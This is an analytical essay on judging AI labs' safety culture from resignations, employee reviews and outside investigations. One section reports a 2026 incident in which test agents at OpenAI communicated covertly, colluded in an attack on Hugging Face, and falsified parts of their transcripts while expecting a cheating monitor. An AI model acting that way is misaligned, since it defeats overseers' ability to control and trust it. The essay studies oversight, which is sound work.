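The effect is small. After a surprise departure, about 22 companies in 100 had a bad event within a year, compared with about 19 in 100 overall, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If an unexpected resignation from an AI lab were equally informative about its safety culture, it would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a decline from 25% to 29%. Five such resignations would raise it only to 45%, even if they were independent.

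Runs of departures may be more informative than single ones. Gocek (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, an investor digest of the published version, reports that clusters of surprise departures were rare but came before worse performance. Gocek also criticises the economists for relying on their model instead of reading what directors had written or asking them, and for not looking at what directors did next. A director who left for a much better post could therefore count as a surprise departure.

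Investors seem to have underreacted to surprise departures from company boards. When a company announced one, its shares fell by only 0.4% to 0.7% on average, and the company then lagged others by roughly a third of a percentage point a month for a year. Newspaper readers may instead overreact to resignations from AI labs, since they hear mainly about the loudest ones. The surprise board departures were nearly all quiet. Among 361 departures whose announcements did not coincide with other company news, only two of the surprises cited a disagreement with management.

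Fahlenbrach and colleagues also asked whether directors leave because they see trouble coming or losing them causes the trouble. They looked at 124 directors who died in office, since a death has nothing to do with the company's prospects. Bad events did not become significantly more common after these deaths, so the economists concluded that directors mostly leave because they anticipate trouble.

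That conclusion is tentative. When the study used only directors' sudden deaths, the estimated effect was 3.6 percentage points, about as large as the original estimate but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study also found weak evidence that losing a director itself contributed to extreme falls in the share price. The results therefore leave open whether a lab that loses its most outspoken safety staff becomes more careless as a result.

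### A rule that makes companies report disagreements

American law requires public companies to explain some director resignations. A company must report a director's resignation to the SEC on Form 8-K within four business days. If the director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies, or practices", and an executive officer knew about it, the company must briefly describe the circumstances. It must also show the director what it has filed, and if the director sends a letter in response, the company must file that too within two business days. If there was no such disagreement, the company doesn't have to give a reason.

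The rule used to be weaker. Gerdes's University of Alabama article *Boardroom Brawls* reports that from 1979 until August 2004, a company had to disclose a dispute only if the director described it in a letter and asked for publication. The SEC proposed the stricter version in 1978, dropped it when companies objected, and returned to it after Enron collapsed.

In *Boardroom brawls*, Agrawal and Chen (2017) studied disputes that became public. They found about 1,100 resignation letters from 1994 to 2006 and identified 181 resignations caused by a dispute. Share prices fell significantly at the news, especially when the dispute was about strategy, financing or managers who put their own interests first. The companies were also more likely than others to lose their stock exchange listing within a year. But they had been performing poorly for up to a year before the disputes, which may have been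 another symptom of a failing business. For most of the period, the sample included only directors who had chosen to write a letter. New directors, entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers were more likely to be involved, and Agrawal agreed that strong personalities were probably part of the reason.

Companies can still get around the stricter rule. In May 2006 the venture capitalist Tom Perkins walked out of a Hewlett-Packard board meeting and resigned. The company had been investigating leaks to the press and had identified another director as the source. Perkins objected that the chairman should have handled the matter privately and that asking the director to resign was too harsh. Hewlett-Packard reported Perkins's resignation four days later without mentioning any disagreement. On its lawyers' advice, it had concluded that he disagreed only with the chairman, not the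 company.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) rejected that distinction, because how a board handles sensitive information is company policy. Hewlett-Packard had disclosed more in September 2006, after Perkins and the SEC's staff began asking questions. The company settled without paying a fine or admitting guilt, the Associated Press reported in *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007).

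Few companies report a disagreement when a director resigns. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov collected 3,825 filings about resignations at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, between 2016 and 2024. Only four, covering 12 people, cited a disagreement. The filings also include senior executives, whose reasons for leaving companies do not have to disclose in the same way, but even if only a tenth concerned directors, the share citing a disagreement would be about 1%. By comparison, Weisband and Franck found that 8.7% of the American officials they counted as resigning protested publicly, though no such disclosure rule applied to them.

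Some undisclosed disputes surfaced later. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company cited no disagreement, but reporters later described his objections to its spending on virtual worlds. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* that directors have their own reasons to hide a dispute, since they may own shares, do business with the company or want seats on other boards. The published version, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, found that directors with better reputations were more likely to resign, as were directors of companies about to perform badly. Directors may also fear lawsuits. Eckstein and Granov argue that two Delaware court decisions in 2013 left it unclear whether a director who resigns in protest could be liable for abandoning shareholders.

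Regulators can check when a director resigned more easily than why. *Director Resignations* (2025) reports that the SEC's staff questioned a report that Klotho Neurosciences had filed five days after the date it first gave for a director's resignation. Regulators would usually need the director's help to detect a hidden disagreement.

The four filings also show that an open protest can be a poor predictor of what comes next. Six directors of the pipeline company Williams resigned together in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive. The shares fell by about 6% in a week, then rose by nearly 50% over the following months, while the company brought in more independent directors. If the protest caused that reform, it prevented the decline that the resignations had seemed to predict. Dominique Mielle resigned in protest as a director of PG&E, a Californian utility, in 2020, after its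 equipment had started deadly wildfires. Her complaint was about the recovery plan and a consultancy, and no director's protest had given warning of the fires.

The rule would cover the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic once those companies went public. If Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, then resigned over how OpenAI tests its models, the company would have to disclose the dispute. If a head of safety who was not a director left over the same dispute, the company would not have to disclose why.

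### Turnover across a whole workforce

*Employee Turnover and Firm Performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) looked beyond directors, who are few and see a company from the top, and used online career profiles to estimate turnover among all of a company's staff. Higher turnover was followed by lower profits relative to assets and slower sales growth in the next quarter. The link was stronger at small and young companies, and it disappeared where turnover was very low, which suggests that a few departures can help. Turnover also predicted later share returns, so investors had not fully taken it into account.

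Turnover might be more informative at AI labs than at most companies because labs are young. But Li and colleagues found only an association, and staff may leave because they can see a bad quarter coming. Profits are also a poor measure of safety, since a lab that rushed its tests might have a very profitable quarter.

*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, by Julie Hancock and four colleagues, combines results from 48 earlier samples and comes closer to measuring safety. Boudreau reports in CFO magazine that the correlation between turnover and profit was −0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. For quality and safety it was −0.12, which is stronger but still weak. If turnover and the quality and safety measure both follow a bell curve, a workplace with above-average turnover has a 54% chance of below-average quality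 and safety, compared with 46% for a workplace with below-average turnover. The likelihood ratio is again about 1.2.

A correlation like this also mixes several causes. Experienced people take their knowledge with them, and their replacements make mistakes. A bad manager may both drive staff out and neglect maintenance. Pooling quality with safety also hides whether a kitchen is slow or dangerous.

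In a 2016 study of American truck drivers, Yueng-hsiang Huang and colleagues found that drivers who rated their company's safety climate higher were more satisfied with their jobs, and that a better climate was associated with lower turnover. This may not mean that a poor safety climate makes people leave, because contented drivers may rate everything about their employer more highly. Drivers also have a personal reason to care about safety, since they can be hurt when the brakes fail. A rushed model release mostly endangers people outside the lab, so researchers who leave over it are acting more on principle than to protect themselves, and fewer people may do that.

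### What employees write in reviews

Employees often notice misconduct, or the pressure that leads to it, long before outsiders do. At Wells Fargo, staff under aggressive sales targets opened two million fake accounts, and many of their colleagues must have known about the targets. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) tested whether such knowledge shows up in anonymous Glassdoor reviews. According to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, the study used reviews of more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words.

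The researchers looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of otherwise similar companies. They combined these words into a risk score and tested it on violations it had not been trained on. The score improved predictions even after they accounted for size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations, and it added predictive information beyond the star ratings. It rose before violations came to light and before internal whistleblowers complained, and fell while regulators were acting. It worked best for predicting longer-term risk at companies with little history of misconduct.

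Some of the words in employee reviews that signalled violations were unexpected. Good Jobs First, whose violations database the researchers used, repeats examples from The Wall Street Journal that include "compliance", "strict" and "meritocracy" as well as the more predictable "hostile" and "harass". Someone reading lab employees' reviews for signs of carelessness might well find "strict" reassuring. Campbell and Shang could discover these links only because they had many recorded violations to compare with the reviews. A regulator had to catch each violation, so their score may partly predict who gets caught. The study of confidentiality laws also suggests that reviewers leave out what their contracts forbid.

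It also matters whose reviews one reads. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that employees' overall ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while their companies were committing financial misconduct that was not yet public. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those who were probably managers, and those in the headquarters' home state. These groups were best placed to know about the misconduct. If 100 of a lab's 5,000 employees worked in safety and their ratings fell by a full standard deviation, the company's average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is a tenth of the drop in the study, and an outsider would almost certainly miss it.

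### How the nuclear regulator looks for fear

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks plant workers about safety culture without waiting for them to quit or post reviews. In a 1996 policy statement, it said it expected the companies it regulates to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Its inspectors interview plant staff about whether they would report a problem, whom they would tell, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so. They also examine how the plant handles reported problems and whether workers trust its employee concerns programme, a channel that bypasses their own managers. Workers can also take allegations directly to the commission.

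Inspectors need to interview staff because records alone are ambiguous. If staff report 200 problems one year and 120 the next, the plant may have become safer, or staff may have become more afraid to report problems.

When the commission believes that workers have become reluctant to speak, it can send the company a chilling effect letter, in which it explains its concern and asks what the company will do about it. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in March 2016 after concluding that operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The commission does not have to prove retaliation first. An inspector with these powers could therefore have asked OpenAI's remaining safety staff in October 2026 whether they still felt able to talk to METR, without deciding whether the company had been right to dismiss the three researchers.

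Frightened workers may not trust an inspector who interviews them either. But the inspector chooses whom to interview, and can include people who would never write a resignation letter. A lab could let an outside auditor ask the same questions and publish the answers.

### What carries over to AI labs

Fahlenbrach and colleagues' most useful idea for AI labs is to separate expected departures from surprising ones. Few lab researchers are near retirement age, but a departure can also be expected when someone's shares vest, a rival recruits their whole team, or a period of leave ends. A departure that none of this explains deserves more attention, even if the person leaves without commenting.

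Estimating how much more attention departures deserve is difficult, because safety teams are small and there are few labs. To reliably detect a rise in bad events as small as the one that followed directors' surprise departures, a researcher would need about 2,600 company-years with such a departure and as many without. Five labs would take about a thousand years to produce that much data. A much larger effect would show up sooner, but for now any likelihood ratio for departures from AI labs will depend heavily on judgement.

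Pay also affects how much a resignation reveals. Directors of S&P 500 companies earned an average of $321,220 in 2023, according to Eckstein and Granov, often on top of another career. A lab researcher may give up millions by leaving, so a resignation without a better offer is stronger evidence of conviction than a director's exit. But researchers get better offers far more often. A director who resigns before an accounting scandal may escape the blame, but a researcher who expects a catastrophe for everyone has less to gain from leaving early because changing jobs offers no escape from it.

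Growth makes it harder to tell which departures are surprising. The directors in the study had served for 8.7 years on average, on boards whose size changed little. At a lab that doubles every year, half the staff have been there for less than a year, and last year's departure rate reflects a company that was half the size, with different managers and perhaps different recruits.

AI labs also employ people who doubt that anyone should be making the product, which is rare in other industries. When Steven Shulman resigned in protest from the board of the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2022, he objected to the company's refusal to classify him as independent, not to its business. Suppose a safety researcher has a 20% chance of resigning over safety culture at a careless lab and a 10% chance at a careful one. A resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If another 20% at either lab resign because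 they think nobody should build such systems, and outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, the chances of a resignation rise to 40% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

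## Observations that separate cultural decline from ordinary turnover

If a resignation is only 1.3 times as likely at a careless lab as at a careful one, outsiders can learn very little from the resignation alone, but they can learn more from its circumstances. For example, one researcher might leave for double the pay a week after a share sale, while another might leave with no job lined up a week after managers overrule a test. Both count as one resignation, but the second more strongly suggests cultural decline rather than ordinary turnover.

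The table compares nine kinds of observation under four explanations for the resignations: the safety culture declined, turnover was ordinary, rivals recruited the staff, or the people who left objected to anyone building frontier AI. Timing and destination each take two rows, because opposite findings favour different explanations. Each of the four middle columns shows how probable the observations would be if one of these explanations were the main one. In the last column, "weakly" means that the observation is less than about twice as likely under the favoured explanation as under the next-best one, "moderately" means two to five times as likely, and "strongly" means more than five times.

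| Observation | Cultural decline | Ordinary turnover | Recruitment by rivals | Objection to frontier AI | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff leave faster than comparable colleagues | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Decline or objection, moderately |
| Exits follow a vesting date or share sale | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible | Turnover or recruitment, weakly |
| Exits follow a disputed safety decision | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Decline, moderately |
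| Leavers take better-paid jobs at rivals | Possible | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Recruitment, moderately |
| Leavers give up a lot of money and quit the industry | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Objection, moderately |
| Posts stay empty, or the lab dissolves the team | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Decline, moderately |
| People who did not coordinate make the same specific complaint about safety | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Decline, strongly |
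| Current staff agree with the leaver under their own names | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Decline or objection, moderately |
| Documents confirm a leaver's account of safety losing out | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Decline, strongly |
| The lab weakens or misses its safety commitments | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Decline, moderately |
| Outside evaluators find neglected safeguards | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Decline, weakly |

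These ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured any of them at AI labs. Economists found small effects among company directors, which suggests the true ratios could be lower.

Comparing the resignation rates of safety staff and similarly paid colleagues at the same lab controls for causes that affect everyone, such as a hot job market. But the comparison can't show whether safety staff are leaving because the culture has declined or because they doubt that anyone should build frontier AI, a view that is probably more common on safety teams. Competitors recruiting safety researchers specifically would also raise the resignation rate among safety staff relative to their colleagues.

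A resignation soon after a payout or vesting date is weak evidence about why someone left, because people who have lost faith in a lab often wait for their shares too. A resignation soon after a disputed safety decision is better evidence, provided that the outsider chooses the decision before looking at who left. If a lab has six contested launches a year, two months apart, about half of all resignations will come within a month after a launch by chance alone.

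Another sign is whether the lab tries to replace the people who leave. A lab that loses staff for ordinary reasons normally wants successors, although finding good ones may take months when rivals are competing to hire the same few people. An outsider can therefore check whether the lab advertised the job and whether the team kept its powers.

A specific complaint gets a high rating when several people make it without coordinating, because two people with different grudges are unlikely to invent the same detail, such as a testing period that shrank from three weeks to one. The rating falls to weak if they had read each other's letters. Documents don't have this problem, but a single document covers only one date, so it can show that a lab's safety culture was weak but not that it had declined.

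Open agreement from current staff supports the complaint, but it also suggests that people can criticise the lab without much fear. Whether it favours cultural decline or ordinary turnover as the explanation depends on what the staff agree with.

The last two rows of the table describe the lab rather than the people who left. They could reveal a decline even if nobody had left, and they don't establish why anyone did leave. A lab may also have a good reason to change a commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that Elon Musk's company xAI promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards and had dropped the promise by August. When a company publishes no reasons for such a change, outsiders can't tell whether it is a sensible correction or a retreat. Evaluators' findings get a low rating because careful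 labs have technical failures too.

Some of the features of resignations that attract the most attention do little to distinguish cultural decline from ordinary turnover. The number of exits rises with the size of the lab under all four explanations. Senior people know more, so their testimony may be worth more, but they also have ordinary reasons to leave, since recruiters pursue them hardest and many have already earned most of their shares. Emotional language depends on the writer's temperament and audience. Someone leaving a well-run lab out of fear of the technology may write a more alarming letter than someone who watched managers skip a test.

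### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's departures in 2024 fit the pattern of cultural decline well. The company's AGI-safety staff left faster than ordinary turnover would usually explain, and most of them left after the boardroom fight. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team instead of finding it new leaders. Leike made a specific complaint about computing power, and roughly half a dozen other people told Fortune much the same. Leaked documents confirmed what departing employees had said about the exit agreement.

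Other facts fit cultural decline less well. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded a competitor, as we would expect if recruitment explained the departures. OpenAI's company-wide turnover looked normal. The exit agreement had already threatened departing employees' equity for several years. And the people who complained about computing power had probably talked to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table's rating of "strongly" suggests.

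There is no exact count of OpenAI's safety staff and no record of how often the company refused other research teams' requests for chips. No outsider assessed its safety culture in both 2022 and 2024.

A reader might give the cluster of exits a likelihood ratio of 3, after allowing for reporters' tendency to write about whichever team is shrinking. The evidence about computing power might add a ratio of only 2, because it comes partly from the same circle of people. Together, these ratios raise a 25% probability of decline to 67%. Decline is then the best single explanation, at least for how OpenAI treated the long-term risks of AI, though there is still a one-in-three chance that it is wrong.

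### Anthropic in September 2026

Coxon's resignation fits an objection to the whole enterprise, because he left the industry and gave up shares that would soon have vested. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and Coxon left shortly before then. Neither ordinary turnover nor recruitment explains that timing well.

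He mainly accused Anthropic of racing, which does not imply that it was once more careful. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him about the danger but did not say the culture had declined either.

The best evidence of decline at Anthropic comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, not from Coxon. Version 3 removed the company's commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Stelling and colleagues note that the change came with an explanation, but it still weakened the commitment. It also fits Coxon's complaint, because a company in a race will find it very hard to keep a promise to stop alone. As evidence against decline, Nolan reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. Pausing sets a lab back, though how far depends on how long the pause lasts.

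Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of its safety staff leave each year. Nolan noted that public resignations had mostly targeted OpenAI, but the rising value of Anthropic's shares could explain some of that. Coxon's exit should barely change a reader's estimate of how likely it was that Anthropic's safety culture was declining. The policy change got far fewer headlines than the resignation but deserves more weight.

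### OpenAI from July to October 2026

Five well-known safety people left OpenAI between July and early October 2026, but the company dismissed three of them (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), so comparing the total with a normal resignation rate would be misleading. The dismissals also mean that recruitment by rivals explains little. Objection to frontier AI explains little too, because the three wanted to keep doing their jobs and Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear plants.

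Several observations fit decline. The October exits followed a serious safety failure and came during an argument about how much outsiders should see. OpenAI had only an interim successor for its head of safety systems, and its Preparedness work no longer had a single leader of its own. But those who left did not all make the same complaint. Robinson criticised the habit of releasing systems and repairing them afterwards, while the other three objected to unclear rules about working with outsiders. Those three wrote a joint letter, so they count as one source on what had changed at the company, although each is a separate witness to his or her own case.

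OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model after its own tests found a problem, which does not fit a declining safety culture. The company also reported some of its failures, which a lab that had stopped caring about safety would have been tempted to hide.

Without the policy and messages behind the dismissals, the record is better evidence of a weak safety culture around internal testing than of a declining one. The main sign of change is the three researchers' statement that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next, and they have an obvious interest in describing it that way. A combined likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems fair, which would raise a reader's probability from 25% to between 40% and 50%.

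### What the Hugging Face investigation covered

Evidence from sources other than former staff isn't skewed by who chooses to leave and speak. The most detailed example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the attack on Hugging Face. It describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI's offices.

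OpenAI was running hacking tests on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack. Many agents expected OpenAI's automated scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record, which supervisors rely on.

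These are serious failures of oversight, but they don't establish how people at OpenAI behaved, which is what matters in a study of safety culture. For example, many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why, so an outsider can't tell from the report whether somebody noticed the trouble and intervened.

There were warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, OpenAI said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios made the same point in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An inspector of safety culture would start by asking who saw the signs, whom they told, and whether anyone proposed stopping the tests. But OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited them to the agents' behaviour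 during the attack. Redwood lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs among the subjects left out.

The contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a section on how the company's production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI was watching its customers' agents more closely than its own experiments, even though the experiments involved a more capable unreleased model, and in the nuclear panel's terms its attention did not match the hazard. OpenAI planned to tighten the security of its research systems, add monitoring and centralise its response to incidents. It published the report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand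 and did not check its claims.

Two days later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan. The company may have fixed the worst problems by then, or the attack may have hardly affected its schedule. A dated list of completed repairs would help outsiders tell which happened.

The terms of the investigation also affect how much weight its findings deserve. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says so. It also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some drafting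 and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American plane crash investigators get.

OpenAI's conduct during the investigation is some evidence in its favour. The original plan was two days on site, but after the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put together its data, and later noted that the data were incomplete, the company invited them back twice and supplied more data. A lab that mainly wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit.

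### The July 2026 staff letter

About two weeks after the attack, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask any lab to stop.

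The number of signatures depends on the date. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 a few days later, and the three dismissed researchers put the eventual number from OpenAI at 394.

Signing carried little risk for many of these people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan were among the first names on the list. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also reported that senior executives had signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An employee who signs a statement the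 company helped to write takes much less risk than one who contradicts the chief executive.

Worry about the pace of AI is so common inside the labs that someone will occasionally resign over it even from a lab with excellent testing. The signatures can't be used to rank the labs. Anthropic's 533 would be 18% of a workforce of 3,000 but 9% of one of 6,000, and people may sign because a nearby colleague has.

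The anonymous signatures may be more informative about safety climate. On 28 July, 267 people, or 24%, had withheld their names, even though some of their leaders had signed. Some may have feared their managers, while others may only have wanted to avoid reporters or online abuse. The list evidently records employers for anonymous signatories too, because the four largest employers account for 1,116 signatures and only 867 people gave their names, so someone could compare the anonymous share at each lab. If one lab had a much higher share, that would be a reason to ask its staff why.

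### Ratings of speak-up culture

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can report problems safely. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%.

Anthropic earned its score with an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy, a commitment to protect people who use the channel, and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge. It also got credit for limiting non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation.

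The criterion measures less than its name suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and warned that practice may differ and that some scoring was subjective. They also suggested that companies outside the frontier can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company can quickly write an excellent reporting policy, but its staff may still believe that using it would end their careers.

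OpenAI's revised policy of January 2026 forbids retaliation. A new rating that took the policy into account would presumably be higher, even if managers treated objectors no better than before. The October dismissals came nine months after the policy. If they were retaliation, the policy failed, and otherwise it was never tested, but the rating can't establish whether they were retaliation.

The ratings identify promises that outsiders can hold a company to. Anthropic's policy rules out bans on public criticism, so the company would find it hard to explain why a safety researcher had to sign one. Under California's SB 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company therefore takes on some risk by writing a specific promise, which makes the promise slightly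 better evidence of intent than a speech about values.

### What labs could publish

Labs already hold most of the missing evidence. Publishing a yearly table of safety headcount and exits would do the most to reduce guesswork about base rates. The table would need a fixed definition of safety staff, so that a lab couldn't improve its figures by relabelling engineers. It should separate resignations, dismissals and transfers to other work, and include the same figures for other researchers of similar seniority. If 15% of safety researchers and 14% of other researchers left in a year, a run of farewell posts would be much less cause for alarm than if the figures were 30% and 14%.

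Labs could also publish their standard exit terms and say how many departing employees had signed a promise not to criticise the lab. Outsiders would then know how much to infer from former employees' silence. A list of vesting dates and share sales would let outsiders check whether people tend to leave soon after either.

An anonymous climate survey would reach the people who neither resign nor sign letters. An outside body should run it, ask the same questions each year, and report the response rate and the results for safety staff separately. It could usefully ask whether staff believe they could delay a launch without harming their careers. If agreement fell from 80% to 60% among 100 safety staff, 20 fewer people would agree, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Among 20 safety staff, the same fall could come from four people who were temporarily unhappy. Anonymity is also harder to protect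 in small teams, so a lab might have to combine results from several teams or from two years before publishing them.

A count of internal concerns is as ambiguous at a lab as at a nuclear plant, so a lab should also report how long it took to answer them, how many led to a change, and how many people later complained of retaliation. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log incidents in which agents defy their developers' intentions and to investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the log also recorded who first reported each incident and what happened next, it would help both to investigate incidents and to show how the lab handles internal concerns.

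Labs have answered safety questionnaires before. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the outside organisations that had tested its o3 model. Adding questions about staff exits would take little extra work.

Figures that a lab reports about itself may be unreliable. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's October dismissals had exposed the risks of self-policing. An outside reviewer could check the figures. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that independent reviewers examine whether labs follow their own policies, partly by interviewing staff. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they haven't told senior managers, although others will censor themselves. In the middle version of the proposal, a lab would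 have a review every 12 months, publish the overall result and share a summary privately with key outsiders.

Labs can reasonably object that giving outsiders more access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, somebody who found a weakness during a compliance review later used it to reach a bank's data. Such incidents are a good reason to restrict access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a poor one for withholding the number of safety staff who left last year.

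### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Altman's promise is a useful test of safety culture because it is specific, public and hard to keep. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon the promise.

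OpenAI did not abandon it altogether. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
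| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; then a test of its monitoring | The second assessment has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

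The assessors describe access that falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

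OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the company has not met Altman's commitment, but he welcomed the programme and its choice of partners because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. In the summer, OpenAI had let three people in for six days to study one incident, and by November it had agreed to let in teams from several organisations, some of them for months. Outside access has grown since the attack but still falls well short of what Altman promised. This is at least as consistent with a company that promised too much under pressure as with one whose safety culture is getting worse.

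The rules on talking to staff are more worrying for anyone interested in culture. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would give an employee who wanted to complain about a manager good reason not to try. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

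None of the four is tasked with finding out whether staff feel able to object to a launch. Even with employee-like access, assessors would get only indirect evidence of this, from whatever they happened to notice while studying models.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI had partly kept Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce has said it will publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, so outsiders will be able to compare at least one assessor's access with what Altman promised.
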